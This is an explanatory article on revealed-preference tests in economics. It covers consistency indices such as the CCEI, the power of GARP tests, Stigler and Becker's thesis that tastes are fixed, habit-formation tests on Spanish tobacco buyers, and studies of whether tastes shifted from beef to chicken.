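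- Nora spends 30% of her budget on tea in period 1, and her taste then shifts so that she spends 70% on it in period 2. She buys (3, 3.5) and then (3.5, 3). Each bundle would have cost 9.5 at the other period's prices, so her CCEI is 0.95.
- Omar cares only about tea in period 1 and only about coffee in period 2. He buys (10, 0) and then (0, 10). Each bundle would have cost 20 at the other period's prices, so he passes GARP and his CCEI is 1.

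Omar's tastes changed completely, but he happened to stop liking tea just as it became expensive. If the prices had come in the opposite order, he would have bought (5, 0) and then (0, 5), and his CCEI would have been 0.5. His tastes change by the same amount in both cases.

Polisson and Quah are right that it is coherent to read the shortfall in a score as waste, but that reading applies only to a chooser with fixed tastes. If Nora's tastes really changed, the 5% missing from her score is the waste we would have to assume to keep believing they were fixed, and it does not measure how much they changed.

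Dziewulski (2020), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency*, gives the CCEI a more psychological reading, showing that it is equivalent to a measure of how different two bundles must be before the chooser can tell them apart. On this reading, a low score need not involve a mistake about money or a change of taste.

A shopper's score seems to reflect the setting at least as much as the person. If it measured a general ability to choose well, people who scored well in one setting should also score well in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared 1,055 Chinese shoppers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months with 22 investment decisions that the same people made in an experiment. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices. Scores correlated moderately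 across tasks within an experiment, but only weakly to moderately between types of food and between periods in the supermarket.

### A perfect score with a violation

A record can fail GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose a chooser spends 12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), and then 12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1). In period 1, (4, 4) would also have cost 12, so (2, 5) is revealed preferred to it. In period 2, (2, 5) would have cost only 9, so (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to it, which violates GARP. But at any *e* below 1, the period 1 choice no longer reveals a preference for (2, 5) over (4, 4), so the violation disappears.

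The minimum cost index is also 0 here, because ignoring a tied comparison adds nothing to it. The money pump index is 3/24, or 12.5%. Andrews points out that the money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but that it can jump after a tiny change in what the chooser buys. If (4, 4) had cost slightly more than 12 in period 1, the violation would have disappeared and the index would have dropped from 12.5% to 0. Andrews wants a penalty for training language models, and a measure that changes smoothly is more convenient for that.

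He therefore keeps the CCEI and proves a lemma about how to avoid ties. It assumes that:

- the experimenter draws each set of prices independently from a continuous distribution, with income fixed or drawn independently of the prices;
- the chooser spends the whole budget every time;
- each choice depends only on the prices and income in that round.

With probability one, the CCEI then equals 1 if and only if the record satisfies GARP. In the example, period 1's prices produce a tie with (4, 4) only if they add up to exactly 3, which has probability zero when prices are drawn continuously. The same is true of every other pair of periods. Without ties, every comparison in a violating cycle is between the chosen bundle and a strictly cheaper one. The cycle therefore remains when *e* is slightly below 1, so the CCEI is below 1.

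The assumption that each choice depends only on the current round matters because a chooser who remembered earlier budgets could pick a bundle that lies exactly on one of them. The lemma also doesn't cover experiments with prices in round numbers. Andrews acknowledges that it doesn't answer Echenique's other objections.

### Could the record have failed?

Suppose the chooser has 10 to spend when tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and later has 25 to spend when tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1. Everything affordable in the first period is also affordable in the second, but no bundle that uses up the second budget was affordable in the first. No pair of purchases can then violate GARP, even though the relative prices have reversed. A violation is possible only if the budget lines cross. Rising incomes can easily prevent this, so economists working with survey data have developed ways to construct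 budgets that do cross.

Even when the budgets cross, a violation may be unlikely. The usual measure of this comes from Bronars, who in 1987 used Gary Becker's idea of shoppers who choose at random from their budget lines. The power of the test is the share of these shoppers who violate GARP.

Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend in each period at the tea and coffee prices, and independently picks a share to spend on tea each time, with every share equally likely. The period 1 purchase is affordable in period 2 only if at most a third of the money went on tea. The period 2 purchase is affordable in period 1 only if at least two thirds went on tea. Each condition holds one time in three, and both hold, producing a violation, one time in nine. The test's power is therefore about 11%, so passing with two purchases is very weak evidence of a stable utility function. With five purchases at each set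 of prices, a random shopper fails about 75% of the time.

These figures depend on what "random" means. Shoppers who chose at random but always spent between 40% and 60% on tea would never fail this test. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a more realistic method, in which Andreoni and colleagues draw the random choices from what real people bought. Andreoni and colleagues also proposed an index for records that pass, based on how much the budgets would have to change to produce a violation. In the earlier consistent example, the chooser bought (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5) with budgets of 10, and each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other prices. The budgets would therefore have to grow by 25% before the choices conflicted.

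A test's power to detect random choice can also differ from its power to detect a change of taste. With two goods and two periods, a violation occurs only if the chooser moves towards the good that has become relatively more expensive. The test therefore cannot detect Omar's change of taste with the prices in one order but is certain to detect it with the prices reversed, even though its power against random choice, which is Bronars's measure, is one in nine in both cases.

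Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, combine the pass rate and the difficulty of the test in one number, which they take from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Their measure of predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the share of choosers who pass and *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that would pass. It is near 1 when almost everybody passes a test that almost any other behaviour would fail. It is 0 when people do no better than random choice, and negative when they do worse.

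Suppose that 95% of households pass the test with two purchases. Since 8/9 of the possible outcomes pass, *m* is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80% pass the test with ten purchases, where about 25% of outcomes pass, *m* is 0.55. The 80% pass rate is therefore much stronger evidence for the theory than the 95% rate. When Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of households, they concluded that it can "radically" change how well economic theory seems to perform. However, *m* describes a group of choosers and doesn't show whether any one of them has stable tastes.

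### Errors in the record

The discussion so far has treated the recorded prices and quantities as exact. But people forget purchases and shops record the wrong weight, so a perfectly consistent chooser may seem to violate GARP. In 1985 Varian, and separately Epstein and Yatchew, proposed statistical tests that allow for such errors. The hypothesis is that the true quantities satisfy GARP, and the researcher looks for the smallest adjustment to the recorded quantities that would make them consistent. If the hypothesis is true, replacing the recorded quantities with the true ones would restore consistency, so the smallest adjustment can't be larger than the actual errors. The researcher rejects the hypothesis if the adjustment is larger than recording errors would plausibly produce.

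In the two-period record, the smallest adjustment that removes the violation moves (2, 4) to just below (1.8, 3.6) and (4, 2) to just above (4.2, 2.4). Both bundles then cost about 9 at period 1's prices, but the second costs slightly more, so the chooser could no longer have afforded it. The squared adjustments add up to 0.4. If the errors in the four quantities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the sum of their squares divided by σ² has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time.

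If σ is 0.1 of a packet, the adjustment comes to 0.4/0.01 = 40, and the researcher rejects consistency. If σ is 0.25, it comes to 6.4, and recording errors could explain the whole violation. The verdict therefore depends on σ, which is unknown in most data sets. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the tests for this, and also for assuming the same σ for every good, which means the result can depend on whether the researcher measures tea in packets or grams.

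Aprem and Krishnamurthy use a version that works directly on the Afriat inequalities. They find Φ, the smallest amount of money by which every cost comparison must be relaxed for the inequalities to have a solution. Φ is 2 for the two-period record and 1 for the three-period cycle. They then simulate the errors and record the largest distortion that noise alone causes in any cost comparison. If this distortion is rarely as large as Φ, they reject utility maximisation. Blundell, Browning and Crawford had already extended Varian's test in 2008 to quantities that are themselves statistical estimates, such as average demand in a survey. Their test gives less weight to quantities that are estimated less precisely.

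### How high is high enough?

Many researchers treat a CCEI above some cut-off as close enough to 1 instead of specifying an error distribution. The most familiar cut-off is 0.95, which Varian suggested in 1991. According to Cherchye and colleagues, he admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. Other studies use 0.90 or 0.99. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv had a better reason for choosing 0.90 in their 2007 experiment, since most of the random choosers they simulated scored below it.

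That reason doesn't apply to other experiments, because the range of possible scores depends on the budgets. Suppose a chooser has 110 to spend at prices (10, 11) and again at prices (11, 10). The most inconsistent purchases possible are (0, 10) followed by (10, 0), each of which would have cost 100 at the other period's prices. The CCEI is then 0.91, so nobody facing these budgets could score below a cut-off of 0.90.

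Cherchye and colleagues propose to replace the fixed cut-off with one calculated for each chooser, and to reverse the burden of proof. Their null hypothesis is that the person chooses at random, and they reject it only if the record is more consistent than chance would make it. They model a random chooser as someone who picks the proportions of the goods without regard to prices or income. For such a person, any set of proportions is as likely to turn up with one budget as with another. The test shuffles them:

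1. Compute the CCEI of the actual record.
2. Keep the budgets as they are, but reassign the proportions among them in every possible order, or in a large random sample of orders.
3. Compute the CCEI of each shuffled record.
4. Reject random choice if only a small share of the shuffled records, such as 5%, score at least as high as the real one.

The consistent purchases (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5) have tea-to-coffee ratios of 2:1 and 1:2. Shuffling can swap these ratios. With spending still 10 each time, the swap gives (2, 4) and (4, 2), the record that fails GARP with a CCEI of 0.8. The real record scores higher, but there are only two possible orders, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/2. With three purchases it is 1/6, so rejecting random choice at the 5% level takes at least four purchases, however consistent the chooser is.

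In Cherchye and colleagues' example, nine purchases of two goods have a CCEI of 0.984, which easily passes the two lower cut-offs. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49% have a CCEI at least as high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. In their simulations, the test almost always identified approximate maximisers once there were 20 purchases. With eight purchases of two goods, it identified choosers who were at least 99% efficient only 55% of the time, even at the 10% level.

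This seems a sensible standard for deciding whether a record contains any evidence of maximising, but some consistent choosers cannot meet it. Someone who only ever buys left and right shoes in pairs keeps the same proportions at all prices, so shuffling changes nothing and the test can never reject random choice. Rejecting random choice also does not establish that tastes are stable. Someone with one firm set of tastes for the first ten purchases and another for the next ten would not be choosing at random, and might score better than nearly all the shuffled records.

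## Why did Stigler and Becker treat tastes as fixed, and can that be tested?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. If prices and incomes didn't seem to explain a change in what someone bought, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, including prices that aren't posted in any market, instead of concluding that the person's tastes had changed.

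The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker's point was that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year, so there is nothing to argue about. People usually take the phrase as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to what each side likes.

### A rule about where to look

Stigler and Becker defended the claim that tastes are fixed mainly as a rule of method, although it sounds like a statement of fact. If economists explain a change in behaviour by a change in taste, they have to stop there and leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists. Assuming that tastes are fixed makes them keep searching for an explanation. Stigler and Becker thought that economists should choose whichever approach gives more useful results. They conceded that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof",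 and that anyone could easily list things it had not yet explained, such as inflation.

Stigler and Becker's main objection was that changes in taste can explain too much, because tastes could move in any direction and by any amount. People generally buy less of something when its price rises, so an explanation based on prices rules out some behavior.

Many economists assume that people care less about enjoyment the further off it is. Stigler and Becker applied their rule of fixed tastes strictly and counted this as a change of taste, because a person's liking for consumption in 1984 would have to grow as 1984 approached. They wrote that a consistent version of their theory has no such discounting.

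### What people buy and what they want

The theory behind the rule separates what people buy from what they want. Households combine market goods with their own time and skill to produce the things they enjoy, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A home-cooked dinner, for example, takes ingredients, an hour in the kitchen and some ability to cook. In symbols, a household maximises

*U*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ), where each *Z*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(goods, time, skill, other inputs).

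The *Z*s are the commodities, and the function *U* never changes. Nobody sells commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit. If a dinner takes ingredients costing 5 and an hour of work, its shadow price is 15 for someone who could earn 10 in that hour. If her wage doubles, the shadow price rises to 25, and she may switch to ready meals even though she likes home cooking as much as before.

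Skill can also change, partly through past consumption. Stigler and Becker call skill acquired this way consumption capital.

### Music and heroin

The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that people become better listeners with practice. The same amount of appreciation then takes less listening time, so people consume more of it.

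They explained heroin addiction by the same mechanism in reverse. Heroin produces euphoria, but past use reduces the euphoria that each dose yields. A simplified version of their algebra covers both cases. Let *x* be the hours of music or doses of heroin, *p* the price of each, and *S* the consumption capital, and suppose that the amount of appreciation or euphoria is *M* = *Sx*. One unit of *M* takes 1/*S* hours or doses, so its shadow price is *p*/*S*. Suppose also that a 1% rise in this shadow price reduces the quantity of *M* that people want by about *n*%. Then, for some constant *k*,

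*M* = *k*(*p*/*S*)⁻ⁿ, and so *x* = *M*/*S* = *kp*⁻ⁿ*S*ⁿ⁻¹.

The number *n* is the elasticity of demand. Demand is elastic if *n* is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

- For music, *S* rises with exposure. If *n* is 2 and *S* doubles, appreciation becomes four times as large and the hours spent on it double. If *n* is below 1, appreciation still rises, but the hours fall.
- For heroin, *S* falls with exposure. If *n* is ½ and *S* halves, euphoria falls by 29% while heroin use rises by 41%.

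Stigler and Becker argued that heroin use grows with exposure because the demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with, which reverses the usual claim that addiction makes demand insensitive to price. Their full model also includes foresight. A listener spends extra time on music when young because they will benefit later, and a potential heroin user who foresees the damage uses less or never starts.

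### Custom, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker explained much customary behaviour by the cost of making decisions. For example, a shopper may stick with one supplier because searching for the best price costs *C*. After each search, the price she pays starts at *p* and rises by a fraction *d* per purchase relative to the best deal available. The cheapest policy is to search about once every √(2*C*/*pd*) purchases. If the good costs 4, a search costs 2 and the price rises by 1% each time, she should search once every ten purchases, and in between she will seem to be buying out of habit.

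Stigler and Becker gave a similar explanation for why older people often keep to old ways. Learning to live in a changed environment is an investment, and older people have fewer years in which to benefit from it. Young people may therefore adapt faster even if their tastes are the same.

In Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, *x* units of a product yield *Z* = *g*(*A*)*x* units of a commodity such as prestige, where *A* is the amount of advertising. If the product's price is *p*, the commodity's shadow price is *p*/*g*(*A*). Advertising raises *g* by making buyers believe, correctly or not, that each unit of the product gives them more prestige. Demand for the product then rises because prestige seems cheaper, even though buyers' taste for prestige hasn't changed.

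Stigler and Becker insisted that their account was more than a change of wording. In the conventional theory, firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise. In theirs, a jeweller may have more reason to advertise if cars and furs also confer prestige. Buyers will then take more prestige from jewellery without the shadow price of prestige falling much, so the jeweller can charge more. They noted that this might not follow if competition also made it harder for a firm to set its product apart.

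Stigler and Becker suggested that even fashion, which looks like the clearest case of fickle taste, is consistent with constant tastes. In their account, people buy fashionable things for social distinction, which depends on what others do as well as on their own efforts. When neighbours adopt a new style, a person who doesn't follow loses distinction, and so has a reason to keep up. This would help to explain why clothes, which are visible and don't last long, are often subject to fashion and car pistons are not.

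### Could anything count against it?

In an essay also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Callahan (2001) finds Stigler and Becker's way of talking about tastes startling. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that their tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could reply that the person has become better at appreciating vanilla. But unless we can measure this skill separately from vanilla purchases, the same observations fit both descriptions.

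This reply could explain even the tea and coffee record that fails GARP, (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and then (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Utility could always be tea enjoyment plus coffee enjoyment, while the chooser's skills shift so that a packet of either drink always yields enjoyment equal to its price. Utility would then equal cost, as in the earlier trick, but with fixed tastes.

If skills are unobserved and can take any value, no record of prices and purchases could count against fixed tastes. Letting the skill for just one good vary is nearly always enough to make a record consistent with fixed tastes.

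Stigler and Becker suggested one way to connect the theory with evidence. If use rises with exposure, they wrote, elastic demand points to a beneficial addiction and inelastic demand to a harmful one. This alone doesn't test whether tastes are fixed, because they could be fixed in both cases. It becomes a test when separate evidence shows which kind of addiction it is. If doctors found that a drug had less and less effect on regular users, but those users took more of it over time and their demand was elastic, this would contradict the simplified model above, in which their use should have fallen.

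Rothbard had already attacked justifying the assumption of fixed tastes by its usefulness. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he discusses the economist Charles Kennedy, who admitted that no respectable science would accept the assumption but wanted to keep it so that utility theory could serve some purpose. Rothbard replied that a false assumption cannot help to build a true theory. That seems too strict if the assumption is used only to guide research. Economists who assume fixed tastes may find many price effects that they would otherwise have missed, even if tastes sometimes change. But finding them does not show that prices also explain the remaining cases.

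Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, object that standard rational choice theory attributes all changes in preferences over options to new information, although experience can change them too. This objection applies more to Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, which relies on beliefs, than to their account of music, which relies on experience. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares a model in which only information changes with a second in which prior beliefs can also change and a third in which fundamental desires can change as well.

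The choice between such models affects policy as well as explanation. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?*, calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics on both counts. For example, Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin users who correctly foresaw the consequences are better off than if somebody had stopped them. This follows if heroin leaves their utility function unchanged, but if it changes what they want, we first have to decide whether to judge their welfare by what they wanted before or after taking it.

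### Tying the stock to past purchases

To test whether tastes are fixed, we have to specify what determines consumption capital. The simplest assumption is that it depends only on the chooser's earlier purchases, which we can observe in purchase records.

This can still explain the tea and coffee record. Suppose the chooser drank no tea in the period before the record begins, and let *q* be the number of packets of tea drunk in the previous period. For *a* packets of tea and *b* of coffee, let utility be

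(½ + ¾*q*)*a* + *b*.

In period 1, *q* is 0, so utility is ½*a* + *b*, which is half the cost of the bundle. The purchase (2, 4) gives a utility of 5, the highest possible on a budget of 10. In period 2, *q* is 2, so utility is 2*a* + *b*, which equals the cost of the bundle, and (4, 2) gives the maximum utility of 10. These choices violate GARP, but a fixed utility function that includes past consumption can explain them.

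Data could contradict this explanation, unlike one based on an unobserved skill. If two purchases contradicted each other after the same amount of tea in the previous period, no utility function of this kind would fit. But past amounts are seldom exactly equal in real data, and a single function can rank bundles differently for each past amount. The test would therefore almost never reject the explanation if people ignored the future.

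Crawford (2009) gets a more demanding test in *Habits Revealed* by assuming foresight. In his model, a household's utility each quarter depends on what it consumes that quarter and how much tobacco it consumed the quarter before. The household knows future prices and can borrow and save freely at the going interest rate. It maximises the sum of its utility over all quarters, discounted by a factor of β per quarter.

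A household like this takes future harm into account when it buys tobacco. If a packet costs 5 and will do harm worth 2 next quarter, the last packet it buys must bring enjoyment worth 7 today. In general,

price today = value of the enjoyment today + value of the effect next quarter,

where the last term is negative for tobacco and the household discounts everything to the same date. Nobody observes the two values separately, but they must add up to the price and also satisfy a version of the Afriat inequalities in which last quarter's tobacco counts as an extra good. Once β is fixed, all these conditions are linear. Crawford tries values of β from 0.95 to 1 and uses linear programming to check each one.

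The test also restricts the λs in the Afriat inequalities, which can take any positive values under GARP. A household that can move money freely between dates would do so until the λs were equal, after allowing for interest. The consumer who bought (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) and later (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) passes GARP. With no interest, she fails if the λs must be equal, unless she gives the second period's utility at most half the weight of the first's. In 1989, Martin Browning developed a test of this kind, without habits, for what economists call the life-cycle model.

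### Spanish smokers

Crawford applied the test to 2,388 tobacco-buying households in a Spanish survey covering 1985 to 1997. The survey followed each household for up to eight quarters and recorded its spending on 14 groups of goods. He tested each household separately, which allowed tastes to differ completely between households.

Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, used 671 households from the same survey, all of which bought tobacco in all eight quarters. They replaced last quarter's tobacco with a stock of addiction, which is closer to Stigler and Becker's consumption capital. If *A*ₜ is the stock at the start of a quarter and *Q*ₜ the tobacco bought in it, then

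*A*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*A*ₜ + *Q*ₜ,

where δ is the fraction of the stock that wears off each quarter. They tried values of δ from 0.7 to 1. When δ is 1, only last quarter's tobacco matters, as in Crawford's model.

The survey doesn't record how much anyone smoked before it began, so the researchers estimated the initial stock. They assumed the stock was growing at the same rate as tobacco purchases between the first two quarters. For someone who bought 20 packets and then 22, the growth rate is 0.1, and with δ at 0.9 the initial stock is 20/(0.9 + 0.1) = 20. They also tried slightly higher and lower growth rates. Every later stock then follows from recorded purchases, so they cannot adjust it quarter by quarter to fit the data.

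The table gives results for households that can borrow freely. Power is again the share of random choosers who fail, and *m* is Selten's measure of predictive success.

| Model | Crawford: pass rate | Power | *m* | Demuynck and Verriest: pass rate | Power | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 97% | 4% | 0.011 | 92% | 9% | 0.012 |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 5% | 97% | 0.015 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
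| Last quarter's tobacco | 24% | 75% | −0.002 | 26% | 77% | 0.033 |
| Last two quarters' tobacco | 91% | 20% | 0.115 | 94% | 4% | −0.017 |
| Stock of addiction | – | – | – | 53% | 62% | 0.150 |

Nearly all the households pass GARP, but so do nearly all random choosers, so passing is little evidence that the households' tastes were stable. The high pass rate also means that hardly any of these households needed habits to explain a violation of GARP. Habits instead help to explain the timing of spending, which GARP does not test.

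Adding last quarter's tobacco raises the pass rate in Crawford's sample from 5% to 24%, but the pass rate for random choosers rises about as much. Adding two quarters' tobacco does fairly well in Crawford's sample but slightly worse than chance in Demuynck and Verriest's. The model with a stock of addiction has the highest score in the table. It explains about half the households, while 38% of random choosers pass.

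The test loses power quickly as the model becomes more flexible. When Crawford let every good be habit-forming, 98.5% of households passed, but the test's power fell to 9%. When he also let tobacco have effects for two quarters, all but three households passed. Almost any purchases would then fit the model, much as they would if it included unobserved skills.

A failure is hard to interpret too, because the model assumes much more than stable tastes. Demuynck and Verriest found that allowing for limits on borrowing raises the pass rate for last quarter's tobacco from 26% to 74%, although it lowers the test's power from 77% to 30%. Crawford calculates that half of the households that failed his test would pass if their interest rates were changed by about half a percentage point. A household could easily have paid a slightly different rate from the published average, so many of these failures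 are weak evidence of a change in taste.

The discount factor, β, made little difference among the households that passed. Each value Crawford tried, including β = 1, was consistent with the choices of roughly nine in ten of them. Setting β = 1 means that people don't discount the future, as Stigler and Becker assumed.

### Habit or something else?

Even passing a demanding test wouldn't establish that past consumption explains someone's choices. They might enjoy today's dinner less because of yesterday's, or because of the one planned for tomorrow. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish these two explanations unless we assume more about the utility function. Both explanations link neighbouring periods, so we can attribute the joint effect to the later period as habit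 or to the earlier one as anticipation. The proof doesn't apply to the stock of addiction, which depends on all past consumption.

One alternative is to ask people. Zhou (2019), in *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, used a survey to measure habit formation because economists disagreed about the evidence from individual behaviour. The answers indicated that people form habits from both their own past consumption and other people's, with other people's consumption accounting for about 17% of the total effect. Rothbard would have doubted these answers, because he thought that people value things differently when talking about them than when choosing, and might not tell the truth.

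Another way to restrict the theory is to measure what goods contribute to the things people want. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) treats breakfast cereals as bundles of characteristics such as sugar and sodium, some of which may be habit-forming. The amounts in each cereal are known and fixed, unlike the skills in Stigler and Becker's theory. The test requires that cereal prices be consistent with a set of shadow prices for the characteristics, and that a household's purchases fit a fixed utility function with habits at those shadow prices.

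Using supermarket scanner data, Auer found that far fewer households passed when the model treated them as choosing characteristics instead of cereals. This was because the prices often didn't fit the characteristics model, though many of the discrepancies were small in dollar terms. Where the prices did fit, allowing for habits made some households consistent and moved CCEI scores closer to 1. But people who stock up when cereal is cheap would also link one purchase to the next, without any habit. Auer points out that purchase data can separate habits from stocking up only with an assumption about how purchases relate to what people eat.

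The decay of the stock of addiction could help distinguish a habit from a lasting change in taste. At the slowest rate of decay that Demuynck and Verriest tried, 30% of the stock remains after each quarter without tobacco, so less than 1% is left after a year. Someone who gave up tobacco a year ago should therefore rank it against other goods almost as they did before they started. If they still wanted it much more than before they started, at the same prices, this version of fixed tastes would be wrong. Demuynck and Verriest kept only households that bought tobacco in every quarter, so their sample contains no household that stopped buying it.

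## How do economists test whether tastes changed between periods?

Economists can test the purchases from each period separately, then run a pooled test on both periods. If a chooser's tastes changed once, between the periods, the purchases within each period should be consistent with one another, and contradictions should appear only in the pooled test. A chooser who passes both separate tests but fails the pooled one has therefore shown evidence of a change in tastes between the periods.

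Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend each time, and spends 20% of it on tea before the change and 80% after it.

| | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Bought at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | (2, 4) | (1, 8) |
| After the change | (8, 1) | (4, 2) |

Before the change, the chooser spent 10 on (1, 8) at prices (2, 1), when (2, 4) would have cost 8. The chooser also spent 10 on (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), but this doesn't contradict the first choice, because (1, 8) would have cost 17. The two purchases after the change are consistent for the same reason. But the purchases from both periods together include (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), which contradict each other because each bundle was bought when the other would have cost less.

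On its own, that pair of purchases could come from confusion or from a change of taste. The other two purchases slightly favour a change of taste, because a confused chooser might also have contradicted herself within a period. The evidence is weak because a random shopper passes the test on two purchases at these prices eight times in nine, and so passes the tests for both periods 79% of the time. Each period needs many more purchases before a pass is good evidence of consistent choice.

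A chooser with fixed tastes who makes an occasional mistake could still pass a separate test for each period and fail the pooled test by chance, because the pooled test involves more comparisons. With ten purchases in each period, the separate tests compare 90 pairs in total, and the pooled test adds 100 pairs across periods. A researcher could check for this by randomly dividing the same twenty purchases into two groups of ten many times. If tastes really changed at the suspected date, the groups on either side of it should be more consistent than most of the random groups.

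An experimenter can collect enough choices in each period to test each one separately. National statistics often give just one bundle a year, and a single bundle always passes the test. Most studies of consumption therefore test all the years together. If the choices in two years contradict each other, and the chooser was maximising utility in both, then tastes changed between them.

### Did people go off beef?

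In the 1980s, people in the United States and Australia ate more chicken and less beef than before. Many in the meat industry blamed health worries and wanted to win consumers back with promotion. Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, asked whether prices and total spending on meat could explain the trend without any change in taste.

To show a shift in taste from beef to chicken, the data would have to contain a GARP violation in which the later bundle had more chicken and less beef.

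Chalfant and Alston looked for violations of revealed preference in Australian data on five meats, covering 72 quarters from 1967 to 1984, and in two sets of annual American data that began in 1947. They treated each country as a single consumer and assumed that preferences among meats did not depend on what else people bought. The American data contained no violations. The Australian data contained two, both tiny. In one, consumers could have saved 0.007% of their meat spending in one quarter by buying the other quarter's bundle, and almost 0.08% in the reverse comparison. Leaving out mutton or making small corrections to its figures removed both violations, and there were independent reasons to distrust those figures.

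Price changes could help explain the shift from beef to chicken, since in both Australia and the United States chicken had become cheaper in real terms and beef more expensive. The health explanation also fits the pork figures badly. A general move away from red meat should have reduced pork consumption in both countries, but it rose in Australia and hardly changed in the United States.

### When incomes keep rising

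The main objection to this kind of test is that rising incomes can keep budget lines from crossing, and then no contradiction can occur. Chalfant and Alston report that Landsburg, in *Taste Change in the United Kingdom, 1900-1955* (1981), noticed this in several sets of British data. Walter Thurman raised the same worry about his own finding that American meat consumption over 25 years was consistent with stable preferences.

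Chalfant and Alston first replied by counting the comparisons. In the Australian data, the later bundle was affordable in the earlier quarter for 1,088 of the 2,556 pairs of quarters, and the earlier bundle was affordable in the later quarter for 1,345. A direct contradiction requires both in the same pair, so the data offered many opportunities to find one. In the longer American series, the figures were 73 and 581 out of 666 pairs, so the absence of contradictions there is much weaker evidence of stable tastes.

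Chalfant and Alston's second reply was to remove the growth in spending. Suppose a chooser with 10 to spend buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), and later, with 25 to spend, buys (10, 5) at prices (2, 1). The second bundle would have cost 20 at the first prices, which was more than the chooser had, so the two choices are consistent. But if the chooser always buys the two goods in the same proportions whatever the budget, then 10 would have bought (4, 2) at the later prices, which contradicts the choice of (2, 4). Chalfant and Alston scaled every bundle down this way to the lowest level of real spending in the data and still found no significant violations.

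The adjustment assumes that when total spending on meat rises by 1%, purchases of every meat rise by 1%. If tea were a luxury, someone with stable tastes might buy 2 units of tea and 4 of another good when poor, but 10 units of tea and 5 of the other good when rich. The adjustment would then create a false contradiction between these choices.

Alston and Chalfant's later review of the field, *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, includes an example, adapted from J. Gross, that suggests tiny violations may not be harmless. A consumer with 10,000 to spend in each period spends 10% of it on the first of two goods in one period and 90% in the next. The prices are 99 and 101 in the first period and 100 each in the second, so she buys about (10.1, 89.1) and then (90, 10). In each period, the bundle she bought in the other period would have cost about 9,920. Her tastes have almost completely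 reversed, yet the violation is less than 1% of her budget because prices hardly moved. The Australian violations could therefore be small even if tastes changed a lot. The doubts about the mutton figures are a better reason to discount those violations.

### Ruling out implausible tastes

A utility function that fits the data may still be implausible, for example if it implies that people buy less beef whenever they spend more on meat. Sakong and Hayes (1993), in *Testing the Stability of Preferences*, strengthen the test by ruling out such cases. They consider what a consumer would have bought at the new prices with just enough money to be as well off as before. This bundle is unobserved and depends on how purchases respond to spending. Their program searches for the responses that require the smallest changes in taste, provided that extra spending never reduces purchases of any meat.

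Alston and Chalfant report that American data on beef, pork and chicken from 1971 to 1984 passed GARP but failed once Sakong and Hayes imposed this condition. The changes in taste needed to explain beef consumption were mostly away from beef, whereas random errors in the data would have gone both ways. This looks like a real shift in taste, unless official figures missed a growing amount of beef as butchers changed how they trimmed it.

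Alston and Chalfant used the same method on 48 quarters of Australian data from 1977 to 1988 and found no shift in tastes from beef to chicken. When they assumed that purchases of every meat rose in proportion to spending, the implied changes in taste added up to 0.57 kg towards beef and 0.97 kg away from chicken, the opposite of the popular story. Average consumption per person was 11.28 kg of beef and 5.10 kg of chicken each quarter. The changes also went back and forth from one quarter to the next, as recording errors or seasonal habits would, and a looser assumption about spending gave similar totals. Alston and Chalfant doubted that any of the totals differed significantly from zero.

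Burton and Young (1991), in *Non-Parametric Tests for Changes in Consumer Preferences for Meat in Great Britain*, found that stable preferences could explain how British purchases of meat and fish had changed since the 1960s. They used the ordinary test, which the American data also passed, so a stricter one might have found a shift in the British data too.

### Breaks in a demand system

The more traditional approach is to estimate the coefficients of demand equations. A typical system has one equation for each good, giving that good's share of spending as a function of prices and total spending. Economists then test for a structural break, which is a change in the coefficients at some date. The Chow test, for instance, uses the same within-and-pooled design as before, but with equations in place of GARP. It compares how well one set of coefficients fits all the years with how well separate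 sets fit the years before and after the date.

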